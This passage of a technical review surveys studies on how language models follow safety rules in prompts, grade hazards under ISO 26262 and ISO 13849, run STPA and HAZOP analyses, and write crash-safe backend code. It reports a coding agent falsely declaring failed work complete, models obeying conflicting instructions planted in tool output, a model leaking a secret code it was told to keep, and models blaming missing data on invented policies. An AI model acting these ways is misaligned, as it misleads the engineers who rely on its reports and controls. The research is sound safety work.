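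Eliav also compared ways of presenting the same rules, and the results show that a layout that works for one model may not work for another. Headings and bullet points had no reliable advantage over plain lines. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5. When 40 rules were written as continuous prose instead of plain lines, Gemini Flash's compliance dropped by 18 points, while the other models hardly changed.

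### Long sessions and fading prohibitions

Vasileva and Eliav tested single answers. An engineer may instead work with a model for an afternoon, pasting in data sheets, test logs and revisions, which put more and more text between the system prompt and the model's next answer.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in a scripted session about a faulty web application. Early on, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as quoting an incident number in every answer, and five were prohibitions, such as using no bullet points. Gamage then added descriptions of 20 extra tools, about 10,000 tokens, and later asked for a long report to which all eight rules applied. Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16. It quoted the incident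 number every time, so someone checking only for that number would have thought the model was still following its instructions.

Two of the other three models with comparable data also stopped following prohibitions but kept following requirements, whereas Gemma 4 31B broke almost none of the rules at any stage. Failures increased with the amount of text in the session rather than the number of turns. A rule such as "Never include a bypass" has the same form as a ban on bullet points. Gamage argues that a ban on revealing passwords, which also has this form, should fade in the same way, but did not test this.

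Other evidence suggests that models sometimes keep prohibitions well. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving a harder task. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with requirements that applied at the end of the answer fell by up to 50%. In Vasileva's tests, a ban on a single word was among the rules that models kept most reliably.

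The difference may lie in what the model would do without the rule. Models tend to write long reports with bullet points, but they can usually avoid one particular word. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the same pattern in programming. Compliance was above 99% when a rule matched the code the model would have written anyway, with a gap of 9.3 points when a rule went against it. For the vessel, this suggests paying most attention to rules that depart from common programming habits, such as a rule that a missing signal counts as a vote to close.

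### Rules files for coding agents

Coding agents are models that edit files and run programs with little supervision. Programmers give them standing instructions in a text file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. These files provide some of the best evidence on how standing instructions work in real technical projects.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examines 621 versions of such files from 268 software projects, along with 6,541 changes that agents had made there, using scripts written to check whether the changes complied with the instructions. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never. If an agent never follows a rule, running it again will not help, so a team has to find out which of its rules the agent ignores.

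Much of the advice on writing configuration files for coding agents concerns their length and order. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this advice in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by checking whether it followed a rule to start every new or changed function with a fixed comment. Compliance did not detectably change with the length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule, the number of files or whether a second file contradicted the rule. McMillan measured compliance with only this one simple rule, so the result does not show that an agent would follow every rule in a 500-line file.

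The task and the amount of code both made a larger difference. Two of the tasks differed by 26 points, and each additional function in a session lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. The decline was uneven, and much of it came within the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis, so it needs confirmation, but it is a reason to ask for a few functions at a time.

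### Conflicting instructions

Rules 4 and 12 of the vessel prompt conflict if the specification does not mention an alarm. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, accidentally created a similar conflict in a 278-word rules file for four coding agents. One rule was to do exactly what the task asked, and another was to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request. The tasks did not ask for these keys. Three agents mostly followed the task. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of 36 steps it reported the task complete although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests all passed. Dhuri ran each condition once and wrote the hidden tests to favour one reading of the conflict, so the experiment shows that two sensible rules can lead an agent to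 report wrong work as complete, but not how often this happens.

The system prompt can also conflict with later text. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested how well 32 model configurations respect the instruction hierarchy. When a user's request contradicted the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When text returned by a tool contained the conflicting instruction, they followed the higher-ranking instructions only 69.6% of the time. For the vessel, such text could be a supplier's data sheet that contains the line "set the shutdown to 10 bar". Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Stricter wording in the system prompt, including warnings not to trust tool output, helped some models and not others.

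Models are less likely to keep a system prompt rule when more conversation separates it from a conflicting request. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Gemma 4 31B in the system prompt to answer only in English and later asked it to answer in French. It kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one unrelated exchange, and never after eight. They also read the reasoning that several models wrote before answering. Sometimes the reasoning overlooked the rule, and sometimes it gave priority to the wrong instruction. In other cases the reasoning was correct but the answer still broke the rule. For example, one model's reasoning included the rule that it must not reveal a secret code, but its answer contained the secret code. An engineer therefore can't take a model's correct explanation of a rule as evidence that the program it writes obeys that rule.

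Such large differences between models and situations may be one reason why research on system prompts has reached conflicting conclusions. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. They warn that policies that rely on such instructions may create a "false sense of control".

### A side effect of safety wording

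Adding general safety language to a system prompt can lead a model to blame missing data on a policy that does not exist. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested four models with simulated business tools that returned empty or broken data without an error message. Under a neutral system prompt, the models blamed a nonexistent policy in 1 of 396 answers (0.25%). When Singh added an instruction to prioritise privacy and data security, they did so in 15 of 380 (3.95%). In one case, a model attributed a missing contract clause to privacy concerns, although the tool had returned no usable data. The models were old (two versions of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3), and all the cases involved sensitive material such as medical records or contracts, so the effect may be smaller in engineering. If it did occur there, an engineer might look for an access restriction when the simulator was broken.

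Even under the neutral prompt, which had no safety wording, the models made a more dangerous error in 56.6% of answers. They treated the empty or broken data as a genuine result, for example by reporting that an account had no transactions. A model could likewise report that the pressure never exceeded its limit when a pressure simulation had returned nothing.

### A drafting procedure

Hardly any of this evidence comes from the design of safety functions, so the following steps are a starting point, and a team should test the resulting prompt on its own tasks.

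The first step is to move rules from the prompt into code wherever a program can enforce or check them. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) compares the two approaches on choosing which clinical-guideline scenario applies to a patient. Putting the guideline's entry rules in the prompt raised exact agreement with the reference answers from 38.3% to 59.5%. Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples brought no consistent further gain. A program that executed the rules reached 79.9%.

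Programmers can do the same with a coding agent's rules file. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that turns the file's instructions into checks that run outside the agent. A language model writes the checks, though, so an engineer has to review them as well. Dhuri's experiment included a simpler safeguard, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a service. Agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter stopped all of them.

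For the vessel, an engineer could write and test one block of code that reads the currents, counts the votes, cuts the power and holds the valve closed until a valid reset. The model's draft would only call this block, which would handle rules 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. A script could enforce rules 9 and 10 by rejecting any draft that commands the valve by another route or omits a unit. Only rules 4, 6, 11 and 12 would then depend on the prompt. If the model keeps each rule 98% of the time, it keeps all four 92% of the time, compared with 78% for the original twelve. This leaves the model less to design, but a mistake in its part is also less likely to disable the shutdown.

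Next, the engineer should resolve conflicts among the remaining rules, for example by adding "apart from the alarm in rule 4" to rule 12, and state each rule as a short, direct instruction. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested four wordings of a rule to mark every changed function with a comment. These are the shares of sessions in which every function complied:

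| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment…") | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify… without") | 70.7% | 17.3% |

For Opus 5, the difference between the direct wording and the prohibition was not statistically significant. Giving a reason lowered compliance for Sonnet 5 but raised it from 6.7% to 20.4% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each type, so part of the difference may come from the particular sentences.

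About 31% of the prompts that *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected from software contain at least one negative instruction. Mentioning a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it, as happened in just over a quarter of the failures analysed in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026). But the benefit of positive phrasing may come partly from brevity and word order. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), one instruction with "avoid" scored 20.5 points lower than a positive version, yet just moving the target word towards the end of the positive version lowered its score by 18.2 points. If rule 8 had to stay in the prompt, it could reasonably be phrased positively as "Accept a reset only when fewer than two votes to close remain".

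Each rule should also be specific enough that someone can tell whether the model has kept it. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a conversational agent against its own system prompt and found that the agent followed only rules it could be graded on, and none of the rules about how to behave. Firmer wording against praising participants coincided with a fall in praise from 84% to 52%, although the participants had changed too. "List every assumption" would be easier to check as "After the code, list each value and operating condition that the specification does not give."

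If many rules remain, the engineer can divide them among separate passes. Sonnet 5 kept all of Eliav's 40 rules in 24% of essays, but when given only 10 rules, it kept them all in 94%. If four passes handled ten rules each and none undid the work of another, all 40 would hold about 77% of the time. Eliav did not test this extrapolation, and a later pass can easily break an earlier rule.

More direct evidence supports a separate checking pass. Gemma 4 31B, which never kept to English after eight exchanges, almost always detected the violation when that was its only task. Kariyappa and Suh had models use this ability to review and rewrite their drafts. Across three models, their best checking method reduced violations of the system prompt's formatting rules by 81% to 99%, a much larger gain than Vasileva found from self-correction. Vasileva's models had to repair problems they handled badly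 in the first place, such as wrong word counts, whereas Kariyappa and Suh's mainly had to notice that a later message contradicted an earlier rule.

Finally, the team should repeat the remaining rules with every request for a draft. Kutomanov cites a study of conversations of up to 20 turns in which restating all requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. In Mittal's tests, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before the point in a session where a model starts to break them.

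A single reminder may not last. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to keep a running count over 200 steps while irrelevant text interrupted it at each one. After its first mistake, it received the correct count once. Its recovery lasted to the end in only four of 15 such runs, and in five it never recovered. People forget to repeat rules, so the software that sends the requests should attach them automatically.

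## Hazard analysis and risk grading under different prompts

Someone has to recognise that high pressure can burst the vessel, and decide how dependable the shutdown must be, before an engineer can put "close the valve above 9 bar" into a system prompt. Models can draft both the hazard analysis and the risk grading. They apply a standard's grading rules almost perfectly when the prompt contains them, but they are much worse at judging the facts those rules depend on. The number of hazards they overlook is still largely unmeasured.

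### How a hazard in a car gets its ASIL

Carmakers grade hazards under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. As Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, describes the process, engineers choose the system to analyse, identify its hazards, rate each one and then set safety goals, the top-level requirements for preventing or limiting harm. They rate a malfunction separately for each driving situation, on three scales:

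- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (practically never) to E4 (high probability) and describes how likely a vehicle is to be in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and describes how well the driver or other people could avoid the harm.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL from A to D, where D is the strictest, or into QM (quality management), which means the standard requires no special safety measures. When all three ratings are at least 1, the result depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A zero on any scale means no ASIL is needed.

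*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a car that is slowing down at an urban junction when its drivetrain produces unwanted drive force. The car is travelling at 40 km/h, and a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts chose E4 for exposure and S3 for severity, and they chose C1 for controllability because the driver has room to react. These ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. A model agreed on exposure and severity but chose C3 for controllability, which raised the total to 10 and the grade to ASIL D.

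At a steady 40 km/h, the car would cover the 33 metres in about three seconds, or less if the fault made it accelerate. Whether nearly every driver would brake in time is a matter of judgment, and that judgment changes the grade here by two levels. The model graded the hazard too high, which would have cost the carmaker money without endangering anyone, but grading a hazard too low can leave a dangerous malfunction with no special safety measures.

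### Nine models on 3,000 industrial cases

SAFARI is a collection of 3,000 such cases from car-industry projects, all concerning unintended drive force or torque. Each case lists the manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, other road users, speeds and distances. Certified safety engineers rated every case in workshops. Wu and colleagues gave 1,000 of the cases to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their few-shot prompt contained three similar cases with the experts' answers, and their chain-of-thought prompt added an instruction to write out the causal reasoning before answering. A program then worked out the ASIL from the model's three ratings, so misreading the ASIL table could not lower a model's score.

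QM is much the most common grade in the collection, which makes plain accuracy misleading. Suppose 70% of cases are QM. A model that always answers QM is right 70% of the time and misses every dangerous case. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the macro-F1. For each grade, the F1 score combines precision *P* (the share of the model's answers of that grade that are right) with recall *R* (the share of the true cases of that grade that the model finds):

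F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The macro-F1 is the average of these scores, with every grade counting equally. The model that always answers QM would score 0.82 for QM and zero for each of the other three grades, so its macro-F1 would be about 0.21.

GPT-5.5 with the few-shot prompt achieved the highest macro-F1 of any model, 0.261. The table compares the two prompts for three of the models.

| Model | Macro-F1, few-shot | Macro-F1, chain-of-thought | Accuracy, few-shot | Accuracy, chain-of-thought |
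|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.261 | 0.122 | 41.5% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.259 | 0.202 | 38.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.178 | 0.247 | 23.7% | 53.3% |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered macro-F1 for seven of the nine models but raised accuracy for at least six. This is probably because the models answered QM more often, which is correct for the many harmless cases. Across all nine models, 41.0% of the ASIL A, B and C cases were wrongly graded QM, up from 14.9%. For ASIL C, the highest grade in the collection, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A team that looked only at accuracy could therefore have mistaken the more dangerous prompt for an improvement.

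These disagreements were large. To turn an ASIL C case into QM, a model has to lower its ratings by three steps in total or give a single zero. A model that concludes "the driver can simply brake" and rates controllability C0 therefore removes the whole requirement. Wu and colleagues do not say how often this happened, but controllability was one of the weakest points. All nine models scored lower on both controllability and severity when they wrote out their reasoning, though eight of them got better at estimating how long a fault can last before it causes harm, which is closer to a calculation.

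Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program to grade the cases without a language model. It rates severity as S3 if the other party is a pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise bases the rating on the difference in speed. It rates exposure as E4 for city streets and motorways and E3 for car parks, then lowers the rating by one step for bad weather or poor visibility. It rates controllability as C2 if nobody is driving or the other party is too close, and C0 otherwise. The program's macro-F1 for the ASIL was 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability, it did better than 13 of the 18.

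The models also had to describe each hazard. Another model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1, and its scores agreed well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. With the few-shot prompt, every model scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk. No model scored above 0.2 for the chain of events leading to the accident. Some of these low scores may be unfair. In one printed example, the model loses marks for omitting details such as the downhill road in the experts' description, but the scenario as printed does not say that the road slopes.

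### Disagreement about the right grade

The models may have been marked against one group's conventions. The two reviewers of each SAFARI case agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions before a senior engineer settled their differences. But they had practised together on the same definitions and difficult examples, and the original projects had already approved the analyses they reviewed. Their agreement shows that they applied the same conventions consistently. Engineers at another company might consider 33 metres too short and rate the junction case C2.

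Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that experienced safety engineers legitimately disagree, and that the right rating depends on the setting. For example, an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot might be low-severity in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. If SAFARI's ratings contain unwritten conventions, the models could learn them only from three examples. This might partly explain why chain-of-thought prompting hurt performance, since general reasoning could lead a model away from the examples it was supposed to imitate.

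This objection weakens the claim that the models misjudge risk, but it does not make them usable. A company needs grades that follow its own conventions, or good reasons for departing from them, and a model that turns ASIL C into QM in a tenth of cases provides neither. Wu and colleagues could test how much of the gap is due to convention by asking engineers from another company to grade a few hundred cases without seeing the existing answers. If those engineers did little better than the models, the low scores would mostly reflect company conventions.

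### Machinery grades with the rules in the prompt

Results for machinery look far better. Under ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, engineers decide whether an injury would be slight (S1) or serious (S2), whether exposure is rare (F1) or frequent (F2), and whether a person could avoid the harm (P1) or hardly could (P2). A diagram then gives the required performance level, from a to e. This is equivalent to adding two points for S2 and one each for F2 and P2, where zero points gives level a and four gives level e.

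*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) compares six prompts on Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner. One prompt contained only the scenario and an instruction to act as a safety expert. Others added the standard's rules, step-by-step reasoning, similar past cases, or a combination of these.

The first 100 scenarios used the standard's own terms. In one, a maintenance worker programming a machine could get a slight burn from an electric arc (S1), exposure is infrequent (F1), and avoidance is "scarcely possible" (P2), so the correct answer is level b. With the rules in the prompt, every model got at least 92% of these scenarios right, and several reached 99%. The models also identified every scenario at level e, the most dangerous level. Without the rules, accuracy with step-by-step reasoning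 ranged from 40% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 99% (GPT-5 mini), and o3-mini got 45% right when given only the scenario.

A functional safety engineer then wrote 100 scenarios that avoided the standard's terms, using phrases such as "repetitive short stops near a moving transmission" instead of "frequent". Several models fell to 55–60% with the bare prompt. Adding the rules was again the most reliable choice overall, and brought Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek Reasoner to around 95%.

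Past cases in the prompt helped some models and hurt others. Keeping the rules but replacing step-by-step reasoning with past cases raised Claude Opus 4.1's score from 82% to 99% but lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's from 92% to 72%. Sometimes a model copied a past case's description of avoidance as "scarcely possible" into a new scenario where it did not apply. This usually raised the grade, which is the safer direction, but DeepSeek Reasoner also missed some level e cases.

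Even these good results support only modest claims. By the rule of three, a model that graded all 100 scenarios correctly could still have an error rate of up to 3%. The five runs per model all used the same scenarios, so they do not tighten this bound. One engineer wrote the entire second set, so it represents only one person's way of describing hazards.

### Applying a rule and judging its inputs

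The two sets of results are consistent because the tests required different things of the model. In the machinery scenarios written in the standard's terms, the text already contained the three judgments, and the model had to recognise them and follow the diagram. In SAFARI, a program did the look-up and the model had to supply the judgments, such as deciding from a speed and a distance whether most drivers could stop. The scenarios in the engineer's own words lie in between, because the model had to decide whether "repetitive short stops" counts as frequent.

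*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) found a similar contrast in five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models recognised when one sensor reading exceeded a stated limit at least 97.5% of the time. When several readings were high but each was still below its limit, none of the models consistently gave an early warning. Their scores ranged from 0 to 0.21 on one question and from 0 to 0.59 on another. For the pressure vessel, this suggests that a model might respond properly to 9.1 bar but fail to warn about 8.8 bar combined with a rising temperature and weakening coolant flow.

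Missing rules may also explain part of SAFARI's poor results. Wu and colleagues describe their prompt as three examples and a concise instruction about the required fields. They did not test a version with ISO 26262's full definitions of each rating, which would show how much rule-grounded prompting helps with real cases. Until someone runs that test, the machinery results are no evidence that adding the standard to the prompt would fix the grading of car hazards.

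A team can still make the task easier by replacing judgments with written rules. ISO 13849, for example, treats exposure as frequent when someone enters the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes. A carmaker could similarly define controllability by comparing the time to impact with the time a driver needs to react and brake. Ordinary software can then apply the rule, and engineers can concentrate on cases it does not cover. The machinery study recommends a similar division, in which the model extracts the three ratings, a fixed procedure computes the level, and a person handles uncertain cases at level e.

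Newer models may judge better than the ones tested. The machinery tests used models from 2025, and developers have since released stronger models than GPT-5.5. But within SAFARI, larger models did not reliably do better. With the few-shot prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.259 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.208. GPT-5.4-mini also beat the largest Qwen model. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model's general ability carries over to risk grading.

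### Finding hazards with STPA and HAZOP

All this grading assumes that someone has already found the hazard. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, is one method for finding hazards. It looks for accidents that can happen even when no component has failed, because the parts of a system interact badly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe its four steps in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause each one.

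A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the command that closes the vessel's inlet valve, they might be:

- The logic does not give the command when the pressure is too high.
- It gives the command when closing the valve is dangerous, for instance because the inlet also supplies coolant to a reaction.
- It gives the command too late.
- It stops the command too soon, so the valve reopens while the pressure is still rising.

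In the coolant example, a model that perfectly followed a system prompt rule to close the valve above 9 bar would make the vessel more dangerous. The method also produces a lot of paperwork, which gives engineers a reason to want a model's help. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that might cause them.

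The first experiments used early versions of ChatGPT. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's analyses of an emergency braking system and an electricity network with published analyses by experts. ChatGPT was not reliable enough to work alone. Following general advice on prompt writing made no significant difference, while prompts written for STPA produced more relevant but less comprehensive results. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, divided automotive hazard analysis into a series of prompts and still considered expert review crucial. Siddique cites two other early sets of hazard analyses. In one, 64% of a model's responses contained something useful. In the other, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed.

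Later tests found similar weaknesses. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own. Both models failed to consider the system as a whole or to build on their answers to earlier prompts. Raeisdanaei and colleagues tried to address such problems by giving GPT-4o the control diagram, the full list of losses and hazards, and a few worked examples. They reported high accuracy, but their test case came from the published STPA handbook, which GPT-4o may have seen in training. They also doubted that models could reason well about severity, and SAFARI has since given that doubt some support.

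Chemical plants more often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the piping diagram and asks what would happen if each part had, say, no flow or too much pressure. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same diagram and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini. All four produced worksheets that scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios in them were valid. Gemini listed the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which only about 13 would be valid even at the highest of those rates.

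Lee and colleagues also found that the models mostly suggested procedures as safeguards. For the vessel, a model might suggest having an operator watch the pressure gauge instead of fitting a stronger vessel or an automatic shutdown. An engineer who accepted such suggestions would rely on the kind of protection that safety standards rank last.

### Fixed slots, specific rules and several models

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool to keep a model from silently skipping a category of hazard. For each control action, the tool creates four empty slots, one for each way the action can be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot with a hazard or explain why none applies.

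They ran the tool on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o found an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 found 183. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 came in between. The numbers differ because the model also lists the controllers and actions from which the tool creates the slots. At four slots per action, 45 entries could come from as few as 12 actions, whereas 183 need at least 46. If a model leaves out the person who resets the vessel's valve, the tool creates no slots for that person's actions, and the analysis misses what happens when the valve is reset too early.

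Tetteh and colleagues had no expert analysis to compare with, so a longer list is not necessarily a better one. Some of the 183 entries may be trivial or wrong, and even the longest list may lack an important hazard.

Specific instructions in the system prompt greatly improved the tool's responses to difficult requests. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults, such as inventing a safety standard or skipping one of the four types of unsafe action. On a scale from 0 to 2, responses averaged 1.03 without extra instructions and 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. With 21 rules about hazard analysis, such as stating a measurable condition in every safety constraint, the average rose to 1.85, and the share of responses with full marks rose from 10% to 80%. The researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring scheme, which may have inflated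 the result.

The rules did not make the tool find more hazards. In another experiment, the tool analysed its own design for problems such as a prompt that changes between runs or a report that goes out with unresolved errors. A fuller set of rules seemed to uncover more of these problems in an early trial, but the effect disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the trial with fixed settings. Over three repeats with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the tool found an average of 143 unsafe control actions without rules and 97 with the full set, although the results varied much less from run to run with the full set. Tetteh and colleagues think the rules focused the analysis, but the tighter prompt could equally have suppressed real hazards, as the 2023 experiment with STPA-specific prompts suggested.

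The choice of model mattered more. The tool's designers had identified eight principles for managing it safely. When the tool analysed itself, it covered all eight with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together, but only three with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the researchers expanded the system description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, the GPT-4o pair also covered all eight. These scores are only a rough guide because they come from a keyword search, which can reward longer text. They still suggest that an engineer should describe the system in detail before spending time on the wording of the instructions.

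Voting between models can reveal hazards that one model found and another missed, but a program must first recognise when two entries mean the same thing. An early version of the tool compared labels and reported total disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. Comparing words helped, and comparing meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more matches. However, a second model added little coverage in the self-analysis. Opus 4.8 covered 17 of 21 general principles alone and 18 with Sonnet 4. Agreement between models is also weak evidence of completeness, because models are prone to common-mode failures.

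### Estimating how many hazards are missing

Engineers most need to know what share of the real hazards a model finds, but these studies hardly measure it. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* comes closest to doing so. The institute tested a workflow on a case of human-machine collaboration in manufacturing. An engineer first corrects the model's description of the system. The model then proposes hazards under standard categories, with relevant safety documents in the prompt, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries. The results were better than an ordinary chatbot's and took experts less effort than a traditional workshop, but they were less complete than an analysis by experts alone. Fraunhofer IKS attributes the gains more to the structure of the work than to clever prompting.

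A team can make its own rough estimate of how many hazards have been missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose an engineer lists 50 hazards for a plant without seeing the model's answer, the model lists 60 valid ones, and 40 appear on both lists. The engineer found two thirds of the model's hazards. If the engineer found the same share of all hazards, there are about 75 in total. The two lists together contain 70, so about five are missing from both.

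The true number is probably higher. The calculation assumes that the engineer and the model find hazards independently, but both are more likely to list the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. The calculation also works only if the engineer writes the first list alone. An engineer who starts from the model's list will tend to think of the same hazards, and both lists could then miss a reaction that keeps heating the vessel after the valve closes.

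## Control and backend software written under safety instructions

Researchers have tested thousands of model-written programs by running them, which can reveal faults in a way that isn't possible with a list of hazards. Many were backend software, which runs on a company's servers and handles orders, payments and accounts, and others were for the controllers that operate valves and machines. Strong models write much safer code when the danger is named in the prompt, but ordinary tests can make unsafe code look safe.

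### A refund that depends on a database setting

*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that needs code for refunding an order. A model wrote a short program that adds the money to the customer's credit, marks the order as refunded and saves both changes. The program passes every ordinary test. But if the server restarts after the program has added 50 to the customer's credit and before it has marked the order, an operator may notice that the job failed and run it again.

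A setting of the database connection determines whether the customer ends up with 50 or 100. By default, Python's sqlite3 database library opens a transaction before the first change, and the database saves either all the changes in a transaction or none of them. The crash therefore cancels the refund, and the second run pays the customer once. In autocommit mode, the database saves each change immediately. The crash leaves the credit in place and the order still marked as paid, so the second run pays again.

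The program's code doesn't show which mode it will run in, because the software that calls it supplies the connection. Both modes are common. Django, a popular web framework, uses autocommit, while the usual Python driver for PostgreSQL opens transactions automatically. Mahmud and colleagues call code like this refund "safe by accident". It passes a crash test in the default mode only because the library supplies protection that the program lacks.

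### Crashing 9,100 programs

To find out how common such code is, Mahmud and colleagues wrote 24 everyday backend tasks, such as transferring money, importing a customer list and sending queued emails, and gave them to ten models. Six were local models, which specialise in code and ran on the researchers' own hardware. The other four, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, were hosted models, which ran on their providers' computers and are mostly larger and newer.

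Each model received every task in a plain version and in versions with one added sentence. The added sentence was either a statement that the code would run in production or a request for data that stays consistent after a crash and code that is safe to run again. The 19 tasks with a database also had a version with a statement that the connection was in autocommit mode. Ten attempts at each version produced 9,100 programs.

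A test program first ran each solution normally and set aside those that did not work. It then reran the working ones and crashed them just before they changed a database or file or sent an email. After each crash, the program restarted the solution, as an operator would, and examined the data. It tested up to 40 crash points in each solution and in both database modes, for a total of 202,401 scenarios. A solution counted as unsafe if any crash left the data half-updated, for example with money taken from one account but not added to the other. For the eight tasks that involve finishing interrupted work, a solution also counted as unsafe if a second run failed or repeated something, such as sending an email.

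This is an unusually clean test of a safety instruction because the prompts differ by one sentence and the verdict depends on the state of the data rather than somebody's opinion of the code. Every task has a safe solution, since the researchers wrote one for each and checked it with the harness. However, none of the tasks involves physical danger, and they are not a random sample of backend work, so the exact percentages apply only to this set.

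### The effect of asking for crash safety

In the default mode, 50% of the local models' working solutions and 26% of the hosted models' were unsafe with the plain prompt. Explicitly asking for crash safety reduced these shares to 37% and 6%, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 3%. Mentioning production, which signals that the code matters but doesn't name the danger, had a much weaker effect. It lowered the hosted models' share by nine percentage points and made no difference to the local models.

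The local models' improvement is doubtful. Their share of working solutions fell from 77% to 72%, and if non-working solutions count as failures, the remaining gain is not statistically significant. They also responded to only part of the request. Afterward, 29% of their working solutions could still repeat finished work when an operator ran them again, compared with 33% before the request. For the hosted models, this share fell from 18% to 0.3%.

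The 37% and 6% both come from the forgiving default mode. Mahmud and colleagues also took the database solutions written under the plain prompt that had survived every crash in that mode and crashed them again in autocommit mode, where 54% left the data half-updated. The table gives the share of working database solutions that were unsafe in autocommit mode.

| Sentence added to the task | Local models | Hosted models |
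|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% |
| The code will run in production | 73% | 43% |
| Request for crash safety | 52% | 27% |
| The connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |

A team that tested only in the default mode would therefore have missed many of the faults that remained after the request. Reading the code might not have revealed them either. Under the plain prompt, 12% of the working database solutions used a Python construction, `with conn:`, that appears to start a transaction but does not do so in autocommit mode. Of these solutions, 73% were safe by accident.

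Stating the mode helped the hosted models about as much as asking for crash safety, but made no significant difference to the local models. A further experiment gave two of the hosted models both sentences. Gemma 4's unsafe share fell to 2%, compared with 51% for the request alone and 28% for the stated mode alone. Flash-Lite's fell to 14%, barely below the 16% with the request alone. At least for strong models, it is therefore worth stating both the property the program must have and the conditions in which it will run.

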